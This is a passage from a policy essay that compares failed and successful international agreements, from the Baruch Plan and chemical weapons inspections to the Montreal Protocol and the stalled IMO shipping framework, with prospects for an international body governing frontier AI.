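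Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a defence against the larger Soviet army, and expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival. Some 40 years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet evidence is still thin, but it supports the view that agreement was unlikely. The dispute over the veto gave both sides a respectable reason to refuse, since neither wanted an agreement on terms the other could accept.

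For AI, the closest parallel is China's fear that a treaty would freeze an American lead. A cap that took effect only after foreign inspectors had surveyed Chinese data centres would repeat the order of steps in Baruch's plan. The most important difference is that both countries already have advanced models, while in 1946 only the United States had the bomb. They can therefore begin with equal steps, such as each declaring one data centre of similar size. Such declarations are also easier to make in stages than the disclosure of atomic secrets was in 1946. But private companies own most of those data centres, so each government would first need legal power to open them.

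### The International Trade Organization

After the Second World War, the United States proposed an International Trade Organization (ITO) to prevent a return to the tariffs and import quotas of the 1930s. Delegates from 56 countries met in Havana in November 1947, but the Soviet Union did not attend. On 24 March 1948, 53 of the 56 countries signed the final text. Argentina and Poland refused, and Turkey delayed its signature. Signing confirmed the wording but did not oblige any country to join.

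The Havana Charter's 106 articles dealt with employment, economic development, foreign investment, commodity agreements and cartels as well as tariffs. Members could bring complaints against each other to the organisation. Each member would have one vote. An executive board of 18 would include the eight members of greatest economic importance, but no member would have a veto.

Most governments waited to see what the United States would do about the Havana Charter. Truman sent it to Congress in April 1949 as a joint resolution, which needed a majority in each house rather than two thirds of the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held hearings a year later but never put the Charter to a vote. On 6 December 1950 the State Department announced that the administration would not submit it again. Liberia and Australia are usually counted as the only countries that ratified the Charter.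 Liberia had accepted it without conditions, while Australia had made its acceptance depend on the United States and Britain.

Protectionists and supporters of free trade in the United States both opposed the International Trade Organization (ITO). Protectionists thought it would take control of tariffs away from Congress, while supporters of free trade complained that its Charter was too weak. For example, the Charter let a member short of foreign currency restrict imports, and in 1948 almost every large trading country except the United States was short of dollars. Americans could therefore expect to follow rules from which their partners were exempt.

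The executive committee of the US Council of the International Chamber of Commerce called the Charter a "dangerous document", objecting that it accepted almost every policy of economic nationalism and would commit members to state planning for full employment. The National Foreign Trade Council and the National Association of Manufacturers also opposed it. Many companies particularly disliked its articles on investment. American negotiators had added the subject to protect companies abroad, but poorer countries secured wording that confirmed their right to restrict foreign owners. Companies thought this left them worse off than having no rules.

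Each exception helped win a signature in Havana. Britain wanted to keep its trade preferences within the Commonwealth, India and Latin American countries wanted to protect new industries, and the United States itself wanted import quotas for farm products. But together, the exceptions made the Charter harder to defend in Washington.

The economist William Diebold, in the classic account *The End of the I.T.O.* (1952), blamed an alliance of "protectionists" and "perfectionists". He thought the text's many compromises left its supporters lukewarm, while its opponents were determined. The historian Susan Aaronson puts more weight on how little the administration did to explain to the public why trade rules mattered. A third explanation is that trade rules were no longer urgent in 1950, because Congress had already dealt with the Marshall Plan and the North Atlantic Treaty, and the Korean War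 began that June.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also made the ITO less necessary. Twenty-three countries negotiated it in 1947, and it applied provisionally from January 1948. It contained most of the Charter's rules on tariffs but not its chapters on employment, investment and cartels. Truman could accept it under powers Congress had already given him. These explanations are compatible, because a coalition of opponents can defeat a compromise more easily when its supporters already have most of what they wanted. It is not known whether the Charter would have passed in 1948, because Truman never asked Congress for a vote that year.

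Governments' appeals on AI have drawn similar complaints. CeSIA found the Paris Call toothless, while American officials have called even milder cooperation bureaucratic. Like the Havana Charter, a longer AI treaty would probably collect exceptions, in this case for military systems, research and countries that are catching up. The most important difference is that frontier AI has no binding agreement to fall back on. Traders lost little when the International Trade Organization failed, because GATT, a narrower binding agreement, was already lowering tariffs. Governments that attempt a broad AI treaty might therefore do well to agree a narrow one first, even though its success could weaken support for the broad one.

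### The verification protocol for biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union was a founding member but ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1994 the members set up a group to draft a legally binding protocol to strengthen compliance. The group met in Geneva from January 1995 and worked by consensus, so any member could block the protocol.

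By the spring of 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned years of disputed drafts into a single text of about 200 pages. It had three main parts. Governments would declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Staff of a new organisation would make short visits to a random selection of those sites, where the host would largely decide what they saw. A member that suspected a violation could ask for a more intrusive investigation.

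On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. He said it would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". Most other delegations had wanted to finish the protocol that year, but they stopped work soon afterwards because few thought it was worth having without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. On the last day of a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for almost a year.

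Mahley's two complaints can both be true, because inspections can miss a weapons programme and still expose secrets. Critics called the complaints contradictory, arguing that inspectors too weak to find weapons should also be too weak to find secrets. Suppose a country declares 40 sites, one of which hides a weapons programme. Inspectors visit four sites a year, and would notice something wrong on one in five visits to the guilty site. Their chance of catching the programme is 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. Each of the 39 innocent sites has a 10% chance every year of a visit in which inspectors might learn something valuable. Cleaning equipment before a visit can hide a weapons programme, but it doesn't hide an honest company's production methods.

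The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug industry's main trade association, had for years accepted investigations when there was evidence of a violation but opposed random visits. Its members feared that a trained visitor could learn a process from the layout of the equipment or take a few cells of a valuable strain, and that the public would assume a visited company was under suspicion. The industry had some experience of inspection, since Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites in 1994 under a separate agreement with the United States and Britain.

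Defenders of the protocol replied that American chemical companies already accepted inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, and that managed access protected their secrets. Britain and several other countries had held practice visits at their own laboratories and plants, and reported that hosts could shield confidential information. Supporters also said that declarations and visits would make it riskier to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate plant, where it had the best cover, and would help governments clear up false suspicions. Nobody, they said, expected random visits to catch a cheat in the act. Some added that American negotiators had spent years weakening the visits to satisfy industry and the Pentagon, and then rejected the text partly because the visits were weak.

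The defenders had the better argument on commercial secrets, because they had evidence from practice visits, while the industry's fears were mostly predictions. Mahley was more convincing on detection, because a biological weapons programme can fit in a small building, use ordinary equipment and destroy its stocks within hours. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, favoured inspections but also concluded in 2001 that the draft was technically weak. She wanted the government to test stronger methods instead of giving up.

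Accounts differ on whether the United States rejected the Biological Weapons Convention protocol on its merits. One stresses the new president, George W. Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto Protocol four months earlier and would announce withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that December. But American agencies had quarrelled over the weapons protocol throughout the Clinton years, and the industry had objected to it before Bush took office.

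Another account stresses military secrets. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet-style germ bomb and a small plant that could make germs, and planned to produce a more potent anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive and legal. Either way, the government had projects it did not want to declare, and these are a concrete example of the "national security" half of Mahley's statement.

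The American refusal in July may also have hidden other countries' objections, because no other government then had to reject the protocol. China, Iran and Pakistan had resisted parts of the inspection system, and several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological materials. Consensus might have failed even if the United States had agreed.

This case resembles the objection to outside testing of AI models. Like drug companies, AI companies worry that expert visitors would learn too much, and their governments may also have military projects to hide. The most important difference is scale, which makes a large training run much harder to hide than a germ laboratory. This helps compute oversight but not model testing, and the advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

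In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that "everyone can trust". He gave few details, but his administration had at least publicly accepted that the convention needs verification.

### The shipping emissions framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 members, sets safety and environmental rules for ships. Its net-zero framework would gradually tighten a limit on emissions from marine fuel and put a price on emissions above the limit. It would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of international shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Revenue from the price would go into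 a fund to reward cleaner fuels and help poorer countries.

On 11 April 2025 an IMO committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. American delegates had left the talks that week, and the US government had threatened "reciprocal measures" if other countries charged American ships. Formal adoption required a second vote in October, with a two-thirds majority of the treaty members present and voting. About 80% of the votes cast in April were in favour, which would have been enough.

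The US government then pressured the supporters. On 10 October the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation published a list of penalties they were considering for countries that voted for the framework. These included barring their ships from American ports, charging them extra port fees, restricting visas for their crews and imposing sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies". On 16 October Trump called the plan a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". Some delegates told journalists that American officials had also threatened them personally.

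The next day Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Adjournment required only a simple majority, so the opponents never had to defeat the framework itself. Even if all 49 countries that opposed the delay had voted to adopt the framework, they would have been far short of two thirds.

Threats like these can work even when they are small compared with what a country stands to gain. Suppose a small country would gain 100 from the new rules, and its vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result. Voting for the rules is then worth 1 to it on average, so an expected penalty of 2 would change its vote. If every supporter reasons this way, they can all give in and lose rules that each of them wanted. A secret ballot would weaken such threats because nobody could tell whom to punish, but citizens would not know how their own government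 had voted.

The threats only partly explain the delay. China, which is less vulnerable than most countries to American port fees and visa restrictions, voted for the draft in April but supported adjournment in October. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the EU and abstained. Oil producers had always opposed a price on emissions, and Pacific island states had abstained in April because they found the draft too weak. Governments also had not settled how the fund would spend its money. Pressure probably changed enough votes to matter, since the margin was eight votes, but the coalition behind the draft already had doubts.

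Talks resumed in London in the spring of 2026 and ended on 1 May without a decision. Between 55 and 59 countries supported the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Under the two-thirds rule, 59 supporters could adopt it only if no more than 29 countries voted against it, and more than 29 countries sided with the United States against it. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that a group of similar size wanted to reopen the talks, and that some of its members wanted to remove the price on emissions entirely. Delegates kept the framework as their main text but agreed to consider alternatives, including one from Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries.

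Both sides claimed success. The US State Department said its coalition had opened the way to a deal without a carbon price, which it regards as a tax on American consumers. The framework's supporters pointed out that it had survived. It also came through talks in early September largely intact, according to Schuler (2026) in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*.

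Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that five days of negotiations ended in November without an agreed text, and that several delegations now argued that the IMO's air-pollution treaty did not permit compulsory payments. Members had approved a draft containing such payments more than a year and a half earlier. On 30 November the IMO extended its regular committee meeting into 4 December, the day reserved for a possible vote on adoption, so no vote took place.

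The committee put off the decision for a second time on 4 December, and talks will continue in 2027. Governments are now due to renegotiate the fuel targets and parts of the pricing system they approved in April 2025, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026). Observers expected the rules to take effect in 2029 instead of 2027. That would be possible if members adopted them by the end of 2027, because they need about 16 months to enter into force.

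World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the core design and blames "a handful" for the delay. But the institute campaigns for the framework, and the nearly equal blocs in May suggest wider opposition. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations asked for a workable global framework because they feared a patchwork of national and regional rules. AI companies have similar reasons to prefer a single set of tests, but that preference did not produce an agreement in shipping.

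The American case against the shipping framework resembles the American case against global AI governance. In both, officials object to an international body whose decisions impose costs on Americans, and they oppose the rules for other countries as well as their own. The most important difference is whether other countries can enforce the rules without American consent. Port officials in Rotterdam or Singapore can inspect any ship that docks there, whoever owns it, so other countries could apply a shipping agreement to American vessels. They can also enforce rules on an AI model that a company sells in their markets, but not on one that it trains and uses only in the United States.

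Washington also has stronger leverage in AI than port fees. Most countries depend on American-designed chips, and the US government already decides who may buy the best of them. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. A government that relies on those chips would have to consider such a threat before joining an AI body that Washington opposed. China could offer its own chips to some of these countries, but they would then depend on a supplier with its own views about what the body should do.

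## Bodies that were created despite the same objections

Drug companies' fear of industrial spying helped defeat the inspection protocol for biological weapons, but chemical companies had the same fear and accepted inspectors. Studying only the failures can't show that an objection prevents agreement, because it leaves out the governments that raised the objection and signed anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer all faced some of the objections that governments now raise about AI, and all three still operate.

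### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, seven years after the vote on the Baruch Plan. His version did not require anybody to hand over mines or plants, and it let the nuclear powers keep their bombs. The IAEA opened in 1957 with the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Its staff helped countries use civilian nuclear technology and checked that they did not divert this help to weapons. The first detailed inspection rules, from 1961, covered only reactors of less than 100 megawatts.

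The agency's work grew with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under inspection. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this exchange as the basis of the system. It also rates the division of authority as unusually clear, because the agency verifies and reports while national regulators control plant safety and energy policy.

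West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn their companies' secrets while American competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer. The standard inspection agreement of the early 1970s also limited routine visits to agreed "strategic points" within each plant.

Those limits helped Iraq hide a weapons programme. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given special powers by the UN Security Council found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, part of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years.

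In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it declares much more of its nuclear work, including some that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to detect traces of undeclared activity. More than 140 states have brought such an agreement into force, but Brazil, which enriches its own uranium, has long refused. The agency's powers grew far beyond those of 1957, as a government worried about overreach might have feared, but the new powers apply only in states that accepted them.

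The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have much lighter duties. They choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and their weapons programmes stay closed to inspectors. Other members have consistently objected to this inequality. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that the IAEA is a model for monitoring regional powers, since great powers have not submitted to similarly invasive checks. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect laboratories in Brazil and Japan but leave most American and Chinese ones uninspected.

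### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is better evidence about great powers because its main duties are the same for every member, including the United States, Russia and China. Members must destroy their chemical weapons under inspection and let inspectors into relevant civilian plants. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

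In a routine industrial inspection, OPCW staff mainly check that a plant's declaration is accurate, according to UK government guidance (2016). India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says the visit starts with a briefing of at most three hours, covering any restrictions on access and the confidentiality rules. Inspectors can then question staff and examine records. By June 2014, the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries and visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society.

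Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, the short-notice visit that one member can demand of another. The state making the request draws a perimeter around the suspected site, and the host can propose a different one. The host must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If one of 20 buildings hides a weapons laboratory and inspectors may enter five, they have a 25% chance of entering the right one, and the host keeps the other 15 closed.

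A host that keeps inspectors out of a room must still try to show by other means that nothing forbidden happens there. IDSA (2013), an Indian defence institute, describes this as a right and an obligation to demonstrate compliance, and adds that members must refrain from unfounded requests.

Similar rules could work in a data centre, where inspectors could pick server halls at random and check the chips with the screens switched off. They would work less well for a model, because the answers that show whether it is dangerous also reveal what it can do. The 108-hour delay would also be a problem, because a developer can move or delete a model in minutes, whereas chemical residues can last for weeks.

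OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The convention nevertheless exempts the organisation from liability if a staff member leaks a secret. Some of the confidentiality rules took years to settle. When the OPCW prepared for its first review conference in 2003, members had still not agreed how to protect secrets in samples sent to outside laboratories.

### Industry support and American exceptions

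The American chemical industry's main trade association advised the negotiators, and its members hosted trial inspections. The association had commercial reasons to support the treaty, because countries that joined had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that didn't. In 1997 it warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the treaty. Drug companies faced no comparable loss when they opposed random visits under the biological weapons protocol. The trade rules may therefore have created some of the industry support that helped the chemical treaty succeed.

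The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, days before it took effect. The treaty does not allow reservations to its articles, but Congress wrote some exceptions into the implementing law of 1998. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, which could block a challenge inspection entirely. Samples also may not leave the country for analysis. Other members followed the treaty more closely. The law published by the Australian Government (2014), for example, contains rules for managed access in challenge inspections.

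A treaty can therefore formally bind a great power and still let it exempt itself. Congress could similarly approve inspections of AI data centres but let the president exclude those that do military work. China would probably claim the same exception, and each side would then have to decide whether the remaining sites were worth inspecting.

### The inspection nobody requests

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not request a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered the case for requesting one over the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which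 killed about 43 people.

States have several reasons to hold back from requesting an inspection: the accused may retaliate with a request of its own, the accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and a guilty state that cleans up in time can claim that inspectors cleared it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains that only members can start an investigation, so the organisation's staff cannot act in the accuser's place. Members have instead requested special missions, including to Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and Britain.

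The procedure may have deterred cheating even though nobody has used it, but the record is not enough to tell. Members have not finished preparing for it. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other points where inspectors could enter, and 107 had not told the organisation which radio frequencies its teams could use.

Inspections based on declarations missed weapons in Syria. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile in 2014, but in May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that President Bashar al-Assad had hidden, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. Inspectors who count only declared chips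 could likewise miss undeclared ones.

The organisation also depends on members that can weaken it without leaving. In October 2026 its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that it was running out of money because members, above all the United States, had paid late. She said it might have to cut core activities.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect in January 1989, after at least 11 parties accounting for two thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it. Because of this threshold, early members did not have to cut back while most large users carried on.

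The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK government, 1990) required industrialised members to hold their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer.

Members also had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year. From 1993, they could no longer subtract exports to non-members from the total that counted towards their limits. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member had to count all 100 tonnes, where before it had counted 70. A non-member could escape the import bans by showing that it followed the rules anyway, so the bans penalised pollution more than the refusal to sign. Members later extended the bans to newly controlled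 chemicals, as UNEP's *Article 4* records.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they did not want to pay for ozone damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none in 1988, even though its rule for tightening the limits should have been very hard for governments to accept. If members could not reach consensus, two thirds of those voting could impose deeper cuts on everyone, as long as they represented at least half of members' consumption. In 1992 members used this power to bring the end of CFC production in industrialised countries forward to 1996, and the change bound all members from September 1993, according to a United Nations handbook. The power covered only chemicals already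 on the list; members added new ones through amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them.

These rules would have odd results if governments copied them for AI and used computing power instead of chemical consumption. The United States has about 75% of computing power and China has 15%, so an agreement that needed members with two thirds of the total could begin without China. The threshold would have to exceed 85% to require both. If votes on stricter limits also had to represent half of all computing power, the United States could block any change on its own, but China could not. A better model is the rule that ozone treaty members adopted in 1990, which requires separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries.

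Few substitutes for CFCs were ready in 1987, although many accounts say that the treaty succeeded because they were available. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when it expected regulation. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of limits gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which then made stricter limits affordable.

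The ozone treaty has no inspectors. Members report their own figures, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where officials then closed illegal producers. Air measurements can't detect AI training runs, although satellite images and electricity use can reveal large data centres.

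### The cases side by side

The entries below are judgments about complicated histories. "Substitute" means something that could replace what members had to give up.

| Case | Main powers | Inspection that protected secrets | Rewards or penalties for outsiders | Industry support | Substitute | Power to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Joined, on easier terms | Largely | Civilian nuclear technology for members | Mixed | Allies' protection, for some | Weak, each state must consent |
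| OPCW | Joined | Yes | Limits on chemical trade | Strong | Other weapons | Moderate, for lists of chemicals |
| Montreal Protocol | Joined | No inspectors | Trade bans, later a fund | Grew from 1986 | New chemicals, still in development | Strong |
| Tin | Partly absent | Not at issue | None, and outsiders gained | Producers in favour | Other materials, which hurt demand | Moderate |
| Coffee | Joined, then lost interest | Not at issue | Importers refused uncertified coffee | Some roasters | Sales to non-members | Moderate |
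| Cocoa | Partly absent | Not at issue | Few | Unclear | Not at issue | Limited by disputes over price |
| Baruch Plan | Soviet Union refused | No | Few | Minor role | None for the bomb | Strong on paper |
| International Trade Organization | United States gave up | Not at issue | Few | Mostly opposed | Not at issue | Limited |
| Biological weapons protocol | United States refused | Yes, in trials | Few | Drug companies opposed random visits | Other weapons | Limited |
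| Shipping emissions | United States opposed | Not at issue | Port checks, a fund | Divided | Cleaner fuels, scarce and costly | Strong |
| AI, December 2026 | Talks only | Unproven for models | Chips and models, without a safety condition | Divided | Smaller models, in part | None |

Chatham House, a London research institute, thinks the main powers' positions are unlikely to change soon. It argues that the United States has no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. It adds that the £100 million Britain initially gave its AI institute for two years was less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. It thinks governments may build a lasting system only after a crisis.

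The IAEA's history partly supports that view, since the discovery in Iraq led to stronger inspections. But the reform took six years, even though the agency already had trained inspectors and agreed procedures. AI has no such body that could be reformed after a crisis.

Governments could offer better rewards for joining. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, with stronger cyber defence as the stated benefit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. If access also depended on common safety tests, this would resemble the IAEA's original exchange. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly proposes that only countries with certified regulation be allowed to import advanced chips. Neither reward would attract the United States, which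 controls the supply of both.

Less ambitious work continues without a common body. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, plans to pursue testing in Europe through French research institutes, UA.News reported. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favours more exchange on risk assessment but said after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews.

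### What so few cases can show

The clearest pattern in the table, that the main powers joined all three successful bodies, explains little because their joining is a large part of what made those bodies successful. Rewards and penalties for outsiders are more informative, since negotiators can choose them. All three successful bodies had them, but so did the coffee agreement, which lost its quotas, and the shipping framework, which remains stalled.

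Luck could also produce such patterns. Suppose none of the six features had any effect and each had a 50% chance of appearing in a given case. Any one feature would still appear in all three successes one time in eight, and at least one of the six would do so about 55% of the time.

The cases are not a random sample either. Writers on AI pick the IAEA and the Montreal Protocol because they are famous successes, and leave out the many proposals that governments dropped before formal talks. Negotiators also weaken a proposal until enough states will accept it. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that this was true of the early cuts in CFCs. Their argument is weaker for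 the later phase-out, which went much further and included countries that had needed money to join.

Comparing similar cases reduces some of these problems. The chemical and biological weapons talks took place within a decade of each other, involved the same great powers and used managed access to protect companies. Unlike the biological protocol, the chemical treaty had trade penalties, industry support and inspectors who could find evidence more easily. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these three advantages, and the political climate had also changed by 2001, but it shows that fear for commercial secrets does not always prevent agreement.

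### Do great powers give up weapons they cannot replace?

Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which great powers agreed to stop developing a powerful weapon without a replacement. They test the claim on treaties that seem to contradict it. When governments banned biological weapons in 1972, they already had nuclear ones, and British analysts had judged that biological weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent to the hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where they had little military use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once better ones seemed possible.

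The paper omits the Chemical Weapons Convention from that discussion, although it lists the convention elsewhere as a precedent for international verification. The convention fits the claim about substitutes, since the great powers had other weapons. But it contradicts another claim in the paper, that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union also stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories for years. Both countries could replace those missiles with others launched from ships and aircraft, so the treaty supports the claim about substitutes and weakens the one about monitoring.

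The claim about substitutes can become circular if an analyst decides that a weapon was replaceable because governments gave it up. The British assessment avoids this because it predates the ban. Naval limits are a harder case. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to restrict battleships, then the strongest warships, and scrapped many of them. But they limited the number and size of battleships without banning them, and could still build cruisers and submarines. Japan left the system in the 1930s.

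For AI, the answer depends on what an agreement restricts. A low cap on training could deprive an army of abilities that smaller models cannot match, and history gives little reason to expect states to accept that. If the cap were high, models below it might do most military work. Shared tests and incident reports would not require anyone to give up a weapon, so the claim does not apply to them.

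### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison, including Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, Rumtin Sepasspour, and Ian Stewart, give several reasons for rejecting it:

- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one narrow use.
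- AI is digital and hard to detect.
- Private companies do much of the research.
- Experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent to what the IAEA verifies, so an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without the knowledge that the agency relies on. The IAEA can measure quantities of nuclear material, and it treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb.

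Supporters of the comparison are usually thinking of chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use product on an international nuclear control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. He concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if better methods, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres unnecessary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents for binding oversight of AI. Gomes argues more modestly for a body that does a similar job to the IAEA without copying its structure.

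Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid methods that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a better argument for studying nuclear history than for copying its institutions. One of the works she reviews, by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Washington and Beijing may also want to keep dangerous AI from smaller states and criminals. An agreement based on that interest could resemble the NPT quite closely, including its light duties for the states with the most powerful technology.
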